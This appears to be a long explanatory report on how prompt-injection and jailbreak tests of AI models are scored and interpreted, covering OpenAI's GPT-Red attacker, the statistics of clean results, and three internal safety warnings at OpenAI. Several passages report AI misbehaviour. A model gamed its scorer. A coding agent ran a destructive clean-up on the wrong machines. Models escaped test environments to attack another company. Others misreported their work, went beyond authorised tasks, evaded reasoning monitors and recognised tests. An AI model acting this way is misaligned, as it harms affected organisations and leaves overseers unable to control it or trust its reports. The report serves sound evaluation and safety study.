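The 0.05% rate means one successful attack per 2,000 queries to the defender. OpenAI divides successful attacks by queries, so every failed attempt lowers the rate, whereas the 84% result counts scenarios. These figures measure different things, as do the furniture retailer's 6.5% and 40%, so they don't show that OpenAI cut GPT-Red's success from 84% to 3.77%. "What a clean test result proves" covers when such rates can be compared.

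GPT-Red's predecessors also learned to exploit the scoring. In one environment, a rule banned certain symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the automatic scorer marked as a violation. OpenAI tightened its scoring for the direct-injection figures in the August update. That makes the 0.05% figure more trustworthy but harder to compare with rates from the older scoring.

The higher rate for indirect injections matters more for agents, which spend much of their time reading other people's text. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* points out that at a rate of about 3.8%, a sizable number of attacks would succeed over hundreds or thousands of attempts. However, Wallace and colleagues say that this test overstates a real attacker's chances because it leaves out the other safeguards in OpenAI's products.

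### From the scores to robustness

The low rates are good evidence that GPT-5.6 resists GPT-Red. They are weaker evidence that it resists attackers in general, because OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks and then tested it with GPT-Red. GPT-Red had finished its own training before it attacked GPT-5.6, so only GPT-5.6 had been trained against its opponent. GPT-Red could still try draft attacks on GPT-5.6 and revise them, so the test did more than replay old attacks.

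Wallace and colleagues warn that a model can learn the particular attacks used in its training and remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt. A harder test would be to train a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6 and see how much the rates rise. OpenAI plans to train stronger versions of GPT-Red.

OpenAI also built both sides, chose the scenarios and scored the results. It has good reason to keep GPT-Red private, since anyone who had it could use it to attack other people's systems, but outsiders can't rerun the test without it.

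The best evidence against these objections is GPT-5.6's performance on unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI trained it on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. OpenAI also held back one set of tasks from each area, such as web search, and left agentic coding out of the training. GPT-5.6 became more resistant to attacks in all of these cases as training went on. By the end, it resisted more than half of the attacks in every test and 89% in its best. That would be hard to explain if it had only learned to recognise the examples it trained on.

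Even so, in the worst case, up to half of the attacks still worked. OpenAI had picked some of them for their strength, and scoring errors keep any model from a perfect result, so ordinary attacks should succeed less often. The attacks people wrote for the 2025 contest all failed, though the scorer wrongly marked one as a success. But those attacks predate GPT-5.6, and a determined person today would try others.

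A model can also seem robust because it refuses more requests or does less. OpenAI says it checked for this with general ability tests and specific tests for refusals of legitimate requests, and found normal abilities unaffected, though this too is OpenAI's own result. The finding is plausible because, in training, the defender had to finish the user's task to earn its reward.

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes less favourable results from a benchmark of indirect injections, apparently published by Anthropic, a rival developer whose own model came first. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, 20.8% against GPT-5.5, 30.4% against Terra and 43.9% against Luna, which did best in OpenAI's test. With a single attempt, they succeeded against Sol 3.1% of the time.

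A rival's benchmark isn't an independent test either, and different attacks can rank the same models differently. But if GPT-5.6 had become much harder to hijack in general, Sol should have clearly outperformed GPT-5.5 on this benchmark. Some of the improvement OpenAI measured may therefore be specific to GPT-Red's style of attack. TechRepublic said in August that independent testing was still needed to find out how well OpenAI's results carry over to other applications.

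GPT-Red's results also don't cover most other hazards. On jailbreaks, which were a smaller part of its training, OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol about as resistant as its recent predecessors. When working as a coding agent inside the company, Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to exceed its instructions, although it rarely did so. In one case, a user told it to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). It could not find them, so it ran a destructive clean-up on three others. No attacker was involved, so even perfect resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented this.

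For some of these hazards, OpenAI ran a separate automated search for jailbreaks and had outside specialists and the UK government's AI Security Institute test its safeguards. According to SiliconANGLE, human testers will keep covering GPT-Red's weak spots, which include long conversations and instructions hidden in images.

On 6 August 2026, three days after adding the GPT-Red results to the system card, OpenAI put a new version of Sol into ChatGPT. The system card for this version, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), gives no GPT-Red result. It reports a perfect score against known attacks through connected services such as email, but GPT-5.3 Instant had already scored 0.998 out of 1, so the test now barely distinguishes the models. The 0.05% figure applies to the July version, which remained in Codex and ChatGPT Work. OpenAI has not shown that it also holds for the new version in ChatGPT.

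For GPT-6 Astra, which followed in September, OpenAI retested jailbreaks from earlier rounds and ran new ones with its latest internal attackers. It also compared Astra with Sol on difficult requests, including some from human red-teamers, and reported that Astra answered more safely.

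## What a clean test result proves

Suppose a developer sends its model 520 harmful requests, the number in the widely used public benchmark AdvBench, and the model refuses them all. A system card might report this as an attack success rate of 0%, but the result doesn't prove that the model never fails. A model that fails fairly often could still pass by luck, and a short calculation gives the probability.

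### The 3/n bound

Let *p* be the model's true failure rate, the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen request. If the trials are independent, the model passes all *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that fails on 1% of requests would pass all 520 only about 0.5% of the time, while one that fails on 0.1% would pass them all about 59% of the time. A clean result is therefore strong evidence against a 1% failure rate but only weak evidence against a 0.1% rate.

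The usual convention is to look for the rate at which a clean result would be a 5% fluke, so that (1 − *p*)⁵²⁰ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives 520 × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/520, or 0.58%. Without the approximations it is 0.57%, or one request in 174. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after *n* clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out for doctors in 1983, in a paper titled *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

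If the furniture retailer's assistant had passed such a test and then held 100,000 similar conversations, a failure rate at the bound would mean about 570 failures. The true number might be zero, but the retailer couldn't determine that from the test.

In practice, clean results often come from fewer trials. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the upper bound on the attack success rate is about 2.3%. That is a good result for a browser agent, but it is far from proof that prompt injection is solved.

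### What the bound assumes

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that the test inputs resemble those the system will receive in use, and that the judge detects failures. All three are doubtful in practice, and when they fail the true bound is usually higher.

Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so the results are not independent. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey research, which divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average number of prompts in a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 520 prompts count as about 274 independent ones and the bound rises to roughly 1.1%. With families of 25 and the same correlation, it rises to about 2%. These are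 approximations, and Kaur recommends publishing the ordinary bound beside one from a statistical model that accounts for the clustering directly.

Sampling several responses to each prompt can cause a similar problem. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that four of 328 prompts had drawn a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were more harmful than a refusal. A reader can therefore put the failure rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%, but can't work out the rate per response, which matters more to users.

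Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and a second benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real questions that people had asked chatbots. The benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. This isn't very surprising, because benchmark writers try to imitate attackers and most users aren't attackers. It is harder to tell whether the prompts resemble real attacks, because Kaur knows of no large public collection of such attacks.

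The setting can matter even more than the wording. VentureBeat reports, citing Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, that all 200 prompt-injection attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. The rule of three puts an upper bound of 1.5% on the success rate there. When the same model worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers succeeded at least once within 200 attempts 78.6% of the time. More failed attempts in the coding environment would have lowered the bound there, but they would not have helped estimate the risk in the graphical interface.

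A weak judge also makes clean results easier to get. The retailer's automated judge recognised 11 of the 13 real successes, or 85%. At that rate, the bound for 520 clean prompts rises from 0.57% to 0.57% divided by 0.85, or 0.68%. A judge that missed half of all failures would double the 0.57%. A clean test gives the team no failures to check the judge on, so the team has to supply some, for example by adding harmful answers from another model to the transcripts and counting how many the judge catches.

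### How far a clean result should change our minds

The 95% describes how reliable the method is over many tests. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this particular model fails less than 0.58% of the time. That chance also depends on what we had reason to believe before the test. Kaur's 2026 preprint addresses this with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the result would be under two hypotheses.

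Let *p*₁ be a worrying failure rate and *p*₀ an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio for *n* clean trials is ((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀))ⁿ. The odds of the worrying rate after the test are the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. A ratio near 1 means we have learned almost nothing from the test, and a ratio near 0 means the test has nearly ruled out the worrying rate.

If a failure rate of 0.1% is worrying and 0.05% is acceptable, a result of 520 clean prompts is 0.77 times as likely at the worrying rate as at the acceptable one. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test had odds of 1 to 1. After it, the odds of the worrying rate are 0.77 to 1, so its probability has fallen from 50% to 43.5%.

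The same test is far more useful when the worrying rate is higher. In the table, the acceptable rate is always half the worrying one.

| Worrying failure rate | Chance that a model with this rate passes all 520 prompts | Probability of this rate after a clean test, starting from 50% | Clean prompts needed to keep the chance of a false pass below 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 6.8% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 43.5% | 2,995 |
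| 0.01% | 94.9% | 49.3% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 49.9% | 299,572 |

The comparison with half the rate, though arguably arbitrary and unfavorable to the test, makes less difference than it seems. Even if the alternative to a 0.1% failure rate were a model that never failed, the clean test would still leave the 0.1% rate with a probability of 37%.

Kaur's formula also shows when a clean result is stronger evidence than a failure. For 520 prompts and a worrying rate of 0.1%, a single failure would raise the probability of that rate from 50% to about 61%, which is more than a clean result would change it. At a worrying rate of 1%, we would expect about five failures, so a test with only one would lower the probability to about 13%, though it would still prove that the model can fail.

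How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur imagines a regulator who thinks an unsafe release is a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who starts from even odds. That regulator would need 915 clean prompts to clear a model of a 1% failure rate, 9,204 for 0.1% and 92,097 for 0.01%. ("Testing duties in EU, Chinese and US state law" covers the pass marks that some laws set.) If 100,000 independent prompts is the most anyone can run, then for failure rates below about 0.0014% no clean result can even halve the odds. Kaur argues that for harms this rare and serious, developers should stop building larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

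Kaur wrote the paper alone, and it has not been peer reviewed. Kaur claims no new mathematics and builds on the 1983 bound. The calculations are easy to check, and they hold up. The inputs are less certain, because published failure rates for leading models are scarce and Kaur had to assume most of them. The argument also depends on the trials being approximately independent, and Kaur says the boundary would move if an adaptive method found rare failures much faster than random testing.

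### Attacks that separate safe systems from unsafe ones

Skilled red-teamers choose their prompts deliberately, so a failed attack campaign by a good team can provide as much evidence of safety as thousands of clean benchmark prompts. Suppose a team's campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1 divided by 0.9, or 0.11, and a 50% probability that the system is unsafe falls to 10%. A fixed benchmark used to distinguish a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide equally strong evidence.

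Now suppose another campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of safe ones. Its success rate looks just as impressive, but if it fails, the probability that the system is unsafe drops only to 40%. If it succeeded equally often against both, its failure wouldn't change that probability. Kaur considers attack success rate the wrong way to judge a red-team method because the value of a clean result also depends on how often the attack would have worked on a system safe enough to release.

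The percentages in these examples are Kaur's illustrations, and real ones are hard to get. To measure how often a campaign beats unsafe systems, a developer needs a positive control, a model known to have the weakness. Kaur says developers routinely build such models but almost never publish how the attack did against them. OpenAI came close to such a test with its saved fake chain-of-thought attacks, which nearly always beat GPT-5.1 and mostly failed against GPT-5.6, although it had also trained its newer models to resist that type of attack. The success rate against safe systems is even harder to measure, because someone first has to establish that a system is safe.

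This method also depends on counting trials correctly. An expert who sends a hundred messages, choosing each based on the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting over with a different person or from a new random point. Counting each message as a trial would treat the expert's work as a hundred independent tests.

### When two attack success rates can be compared

A clean result is an attack success rate of zero. Readers mostly see attack success rates in claims that one model has a lower rate than another or than its predecessor. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, such a comparison is meaningful when the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity. They give a medical analogy: nobody would accept that a new drug was better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old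 one.

Some red-team studies compare attack methods that were given different numbers of tries. One study tested two methods of jailbreaking Meta's Llama 2 model and reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one. For the older method, the researchers took one response to each harmful request. For their own, they took 392 responses to each request under various settings, chose the most promising, and counted a success if that one was harmful. Suppose a request has a 1% chance of drawing a harmful answer on each try. Over 392 independent tries, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 98%. Allowing more tries would therefore raise the score from 1% to 98% for the same model and request.

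Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether repetition alone could produce harmful answers. They sent 160 plain requests, without a jailbreak, to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, with its settings adjusted to make the answers more varied. At least one answer counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model, also with about 50 attempts, the best scored 88% and most of the others scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but much of the apparent success of jailbreaks may come from repeated attempts.

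Customers face the same problem with published figures. According to OpenAI, 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. Schneier on Security quotes a rate of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, but that is the chance that an attacker using indirect injections succeeds within 15 attempts, so the two figures aren't comparable. A buyer who compared them might conclude that Sol was forty times harder to hijack, but Sol's rate on the indirect test was 20.0%, ten times that of Opus 5.

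Even when two rates do estimate the same quantity, the judge can distort them. If α is the true success rate, a judge will report, on average, α times the share of real successes it catches, plus (1 − α) times the share of failed attacks it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems on which attacks succeed exactly half the time, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The judge reports 46% for the first system, where it tends to miss successes, and 60% for the second, where it tends to raise false alarms. A reader would think the second system clearly less safe, although only the judge's mistakes differ. Automated judges have made a similar error with a real model, Claude 2.1, often mistaking one of its harmless ways of responding for compliance.

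The requests may also be poor measures of harm. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests in one study's "political activities" category and found only one where complying would clearly break OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were plainly acceptable. A high success rate on those ten may only show that the model answers reasonable questions.

### Many attempts at a low rate

Attackers rarely stop after one attempt, and they usually need only one success. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ. If *p* is 0.05%, the chance of at least one success in 2,000 attempts is 63%. A script can make that many attempts with little effort unless somebody notices and blocks it.

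The 63% is an illustration, not a forecast for GPT-5.6. OpenAI's figure is an average over its own test environments, and TechRepublic points out that such percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which real attempts are not. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had independently had the same 4.7% chance, the formula would predict 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred.

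A likely reason for the shortfall is that success rates vary widely between goals. Attackers achieve some goals quickly and spend their remaining attempts on goals they almost never achieve. For the same reason, two models with the same average can perform very differently against a persistent attacker. When Chouldechova and colleagues made a model's answers more random, attacks' average success rate per attempt stayed near 20% at all but the most extreme settings. But many requests that had almost never worked now had a small chance of working, so the success rate over 49 attempts rose.

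Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Someone who learns from each refusal may do better on the fiftieth attempt than on the first, and the formula then gives too low a figure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that near-identical attempts, random variations and adaptive attacks all produce different curves, and recommends that testers choose the numbers of attempts in advance and report the success rate at each. *Fair ASR* (2026) proposes that researchers who compare attacks give each attack the same number of calls to the target and plot success against calls used. However, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) observes that some methods also use a lot of computing power on helper models between calls, so an equal number of calls doesn't always mean equal effort.

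Companies can also estimate how many attempts an attacker would need. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a small test to estimate the number needed to succeed on a given share of harmful requests, such as 90%. A security team could compare that number with the number of attempts its monitoring would allow. When the method errs, it tends to underestimate attackers' success, so a cautious team would leave a wide margin between the two.

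### Forecasts of failures too rare to observe

A test with no failures can still contain information about how likely failures are. A prompt that the model refused may have had a one-in-a-million chance of drawing a harmful answer, or a one-in-fifty chance, which would be a warning even though nothing went wrong in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these near misses to predict failures in much larger deployments.

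Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested several Claude models. For each query in a small test, they estimated the probability that the model would produce a particular harmful output. The danger in a large deployment comes mainly from the worst few queries, so they looked at how the highest probability grows with the number of queries. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as record floods, suggests that the highest probability, suitably transformed, should rise in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. They fitted a line to the ten highest results in the small test and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

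To check the forecasts, the researchers had another model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared them with results from separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000. It was too low in 34% of cases, whereas a simpler statistical method was too low in 72%. Some misses were very large, since the average error for the worst query was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50.

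An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten could still help a developer decide whether a failure is likely once a month or once a century, whereas the rule of three gives only an upper limit. It is less clear whether the forecasts apply outside the experiment. Most of them concerned the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which is quick to compute but misses other ways of conveying the same information. In a smaller experiment that counted actual answers containing the keyword, the team correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

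Jones and colleagues also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source. Their method accounts for a deployment being larger than the test, but not for other differences between the two. In particular, their simulated attackers never adapted to the model's replies. The deployments were at most a thousand times the size of the tests, while popular models answer billions of queries a day, and nobody has checked whether the forecasts hold at that scale.

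Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that testing only one answer per request can miss harmful answers that appear when the request is repeated. They sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five small models that anyone can download. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. When it answered each 10,000 times, 74% produced at least one. The models' ranking also changed with the number of answers. Llama did no worse than Qwen2.5-7B with one answer per request, but did worse with a thousand or more.

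Generating 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues altered a copy of each model to make it more likely to give harmful answers. They collected harmful answers from the copy and gave less weight to those whose probability the alteration had increased more. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the brute-force results with one-tenth to one-twentieth as many answers. It could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

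They also found that innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. In one case the estimate rose from zero to 14%. A clean result on one wording is therefore weak evidence about another, and a good test would need many wordings as well as many answers. The method needs access to the model's internal workings, which outside testers seldom get, and it still relies on an automated judge that can make mistakes.

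Research on still rarer failures is at an early stage. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, but only in very small models and only for the chance that a particular word fragment comes next. The best method depended on whether they treated underestimates as worse than overestimates. Someone checking for catastrophic failures would usually prefer to overestimate the risk.

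### Models that recognise a test

All of these methods rely on the model behaving the same way in the test as it will in use. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. They warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

If a model recognises the test and behaves well for that reason, all 520 clean answers have the same cause, and adding more prompts won't solve the problem. In effect, the developer has run one trial of whether the model notices the test, and has learned little about how it behaves when it doesn't. The rule of three would still give 0.58%, but that figure would apply only when the model recognises a test.

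A positive control, in which the developer shows that its attack works on a model that has the weakness, may not reveal that a new model recognises the same attack as a test. If the new model does, Kaur notes, the attack would be less informative about it than the control suggested. Tests that closely imitate ordinary use should help, as should checks on the model's behaviour after release.

### The missing human baseline

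A red team can also count too much as harm. If a model explains how to do something dangerous, and the same explanation is on the first page of a web search, the answer breaks the developer's rules but may not make anyone more dangerous. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues observe in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) that red-team exercises usually stop as soon as the harmful content appears. Published reports rarely show what a motivated person could have done with ordinary tools alone.

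Vaccaro and colleagues propose measuring *harmful capability uplift*, which is how much more harm a person could do with the model than without it. They want experiments with at least three conditions: people working with search engines and other ordinary tools, the model working alone, and people working with the model. Uplift is the performance of people with the model divided by that of people without it, so a result of 1 means the model added nothing and 5 means people did five times as well. The model-only condition shows whether people contributed anything or just passed on what the model wrote.

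The ratio can be misleading when the baseline is small. Raising the chance of success from 1% to 5% gives the same uplift as raising it from 10% to 50%, although the second is a much larger increase in danger. If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that the model has made a new kind of harm possible.

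Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they have to use safer tasks that require similar skills, and then show that success at those tasks predicts success at the dangerous one. These experiments also take months, while new models come out much faster.

Uplift studies can also produce misleading clean results. A study may find no significant difference between people with the model and people without it just because it had too few participants. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter. When a study finds no significant uplift, they want the researchers to test whether the data rule out an uplift of that size before anyone calls the model safe.

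The baseline matters most for dangerous knowledge, where a search engine is a real alternative, and much less for many prompt injections. When the retailer's assistant sends a customer's address to a stranger, one verified leak is enough to show the harm, because the stranger could not have used a search engine to find that address in the shop's records.

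## Three internal warnings at OpenAI and what the company did

Finding a fault protects people only if someone with the power to change or delay the product acts on it. OpenAI responded differently to three internal warnings in 2025 and 2026. People at the company had doubts about a ChatGPT update, but OpenAI released it anyway. The update turned out to flatter users, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. People also complained that the company was poorly monitoring models under test, and it reportedly did nothing about this until its models had attacked other organisations. When people at the company found that a new model misreported its own work, OpenAI cancelled the model's launch.

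### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI changed how it trained GPT-4o, a model it had offered in ChatGPT for almost a year. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they probably weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The resulting model was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

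The update's benchmark results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, comparing the reactions of a small number of users given the update with those of users on the old version. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. In-house experts also talked to the model, in what the company calls "vibe checks", and some said it "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly mention sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style.

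No test in the release process measured sycophancy, though staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI reserved red-teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new kinds of product, so a routine change to a model's personality may not have qualified.

OpenAI had favourable results from its automated tests and A/B test, but a few experts felt vaguely uneasy. It relied on the test results, and a week later called that the wrong decision. Willison (2025), who writes a blog about language models, thought the biggest mistake was letting those results override the experts' vibe checks.

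The numbers were also poor evidence against the experts' doubts. People often like flattery, so a sycophantic model should do at least as well as a balanced one in a test of what users like. The likelihood ratio, as used in the previous section, was therefore about 1 or higher, and a good result was no reason for reassurance. The A/B test also counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data OpenAI had just used to train the update. GPT-5.6's tests against GPT-Red had a similar weakness.

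The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, complaints and internal data had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the model reached many people even in a few days.

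OpenAI then changed its release process. It promised to treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also added tests for sycophancy, planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and said it would announce even small updates along with their known limitations. These changes are sensible, but OpenAI did not say who had approved the April update or who would have the authority to block the next one.

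### The employees' emails

The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security measures. Months later, in July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face, an AI company.

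The reporters saw messages between the employees and the executives, so there is little doubt that the warning existed. The claim that nothing changed comes from the employees, who spoke anonymously because they weren't allowed to talk to the press. The article paraphrases the emails and doesn't say which executives answered them. It also doesn't say what monitoring the employees wanted, so readers can't judge whether it would have prevented the July attack. The article discloses that The New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright.

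OpenAI later reviewed its models' past activity and found further cases of unauthorised internet access that it had missed at the time, which supports the substance of the complaint.

Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the newspaper that the company takes security concerns seriously, has internal channels for reporting them, and acted immediately on flaws that outside researchers found. He also said OpenAI recognised "a need to move faster". In his published reply, he neither confirmed nor denied the exchange with the executives.

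Some outside researchers dispute that the company acted immediately. In September, a team at the Objective-See Foundation, a non-profit that studies security and privacy, reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's entire chat history on a compromised device. Patrick Wardle of the foundation said the report stalled in OpenAI's official reporting scheme until he contacted friends at the company and its head of information security, Dane Stuckey. They responded quickly, and OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid the team $500.

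OpenAI eventually did much of the work the employees seem to have wanted. In September, an agent in training got onto the internet through a configuration error, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It then had other AI agents try to break out of its research environments. Since July, OpenAI had kept only a few connections that could reach the internet, for purposes such as logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found weaknesses in almost all of these connections. The company patched software, restricted its networks further and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

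Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI now trains these models without internet access. The company says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors, though a more difficult route may exist. The red-team exercise led to repairs before training restarted, but it took place only after OpenAI's models had broken into other organisations' systems.

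### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the day before the Times published its article, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to GPT-6 Astra planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. In some tests the model inaccurately described what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first.

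NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* adds that the new model tried to use outside tools even when that could create safety risks. The model improved in one way, by being less likely to give up on hard tasks. This persistence may be related to the faults, because an agent that keeps going has more chances to overstep its limits.

OpenAI already had tests for these problems. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has sections on whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users, for example when its search tool is broken. OpenAI had also advertised GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. The testers of GPT-6.1 therefore had a recent standard for comparison, unlike the people who felt uneasy about GPT-4o. But the press reports give neither the failure rates nor the pass mark, so outsiders can't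 tell how far short the model fell.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, publicly explained the decision, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what work it had done. It is unclear from the reports whether Jain made the decision or passed it on.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to go ahead with the launch. The announcement came just before its annual developer conference and on the same day that Anthropic launched a new model, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. But OpenAI also had unusually strong reasons to wait. It had already paused training, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had just called for slower AI development, and a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents was due that week. Without those reasons, the same test results might not have stopped a launch.

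OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a section on "blocker deception". According to the card's summary, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 partly because of a very similar fault. The company may have greatly reduced the fault, or accepted in November what it had rejected in September. Outsiders would need GPT-6.1's scores to find out.

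The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. According to thezvi, merely similar alignment scores for the two models suggest that OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading and alignment becomes harder as models improve. The worry is reasonable, but a model can show more awareness of tests without behaving worse outside them.

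### Who may stop a release

The three cases differ in the evidence behind the warning, what that evidence had to compete with, and who could act on it.

| | GPT-4o update | Employees' emails | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Some experts' feeling that the model was slightly off | Two employees' judgement that monitoring was inadequate | Tests showing more deception than in the previous model |
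| Competing measure | Good evaluation scores and user ratings | Speed of testing | Better persistence on hard tasks |
| Commercial pressure | A version that trial users liked; no known deadline | Executives' wish to release models on time | A rival's launch and a developer conference |
| Power to stop | Someone OpenAI has not named; the testers could only advise | The executives who wanted faster testing | Someone the reports do not name; the head of safety systems spoke for the decision |

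OpenAI held back the model that had failed defined tests and went ahead when the warning was a matter of judgement. A test result may be harder to overrule than someone's judgement, especially for an executive with a launch date to meet. If so, warnings about new kinds of harm will be the easiest to dismiss, because nobody has built tests for those harms yet.

These cases can't show how often companies heed warnings, since we know about them only because they became public. The GPT-4o update and the employees' emails attracted attention after something had gone wrong, and in the third case OpenAI had to explain why an expected model wasn't coming. Companies have little reason to announce that they delayed a feature because a tester objected, and newspapers rarely learn of warnings that executives ignored without any visible harm.

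A fair estimate would require a record of every warning, including false alarms, with what the company did about each one and what happened next. If testers feel uneasy about most updates and most turn out fine, overruling them is sometimes reasonable. OpenAI has described one occasion when its testers were right, but has not said how often their warnings are false alarms.

OpenAI's 2025 reforms would not have helped the two employees much. The reforms let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, but the employees were worried about models still being tested. Models that can act on the internet may do harm before anyone decides whether to release them, so someone also needs the authority to stop a test.

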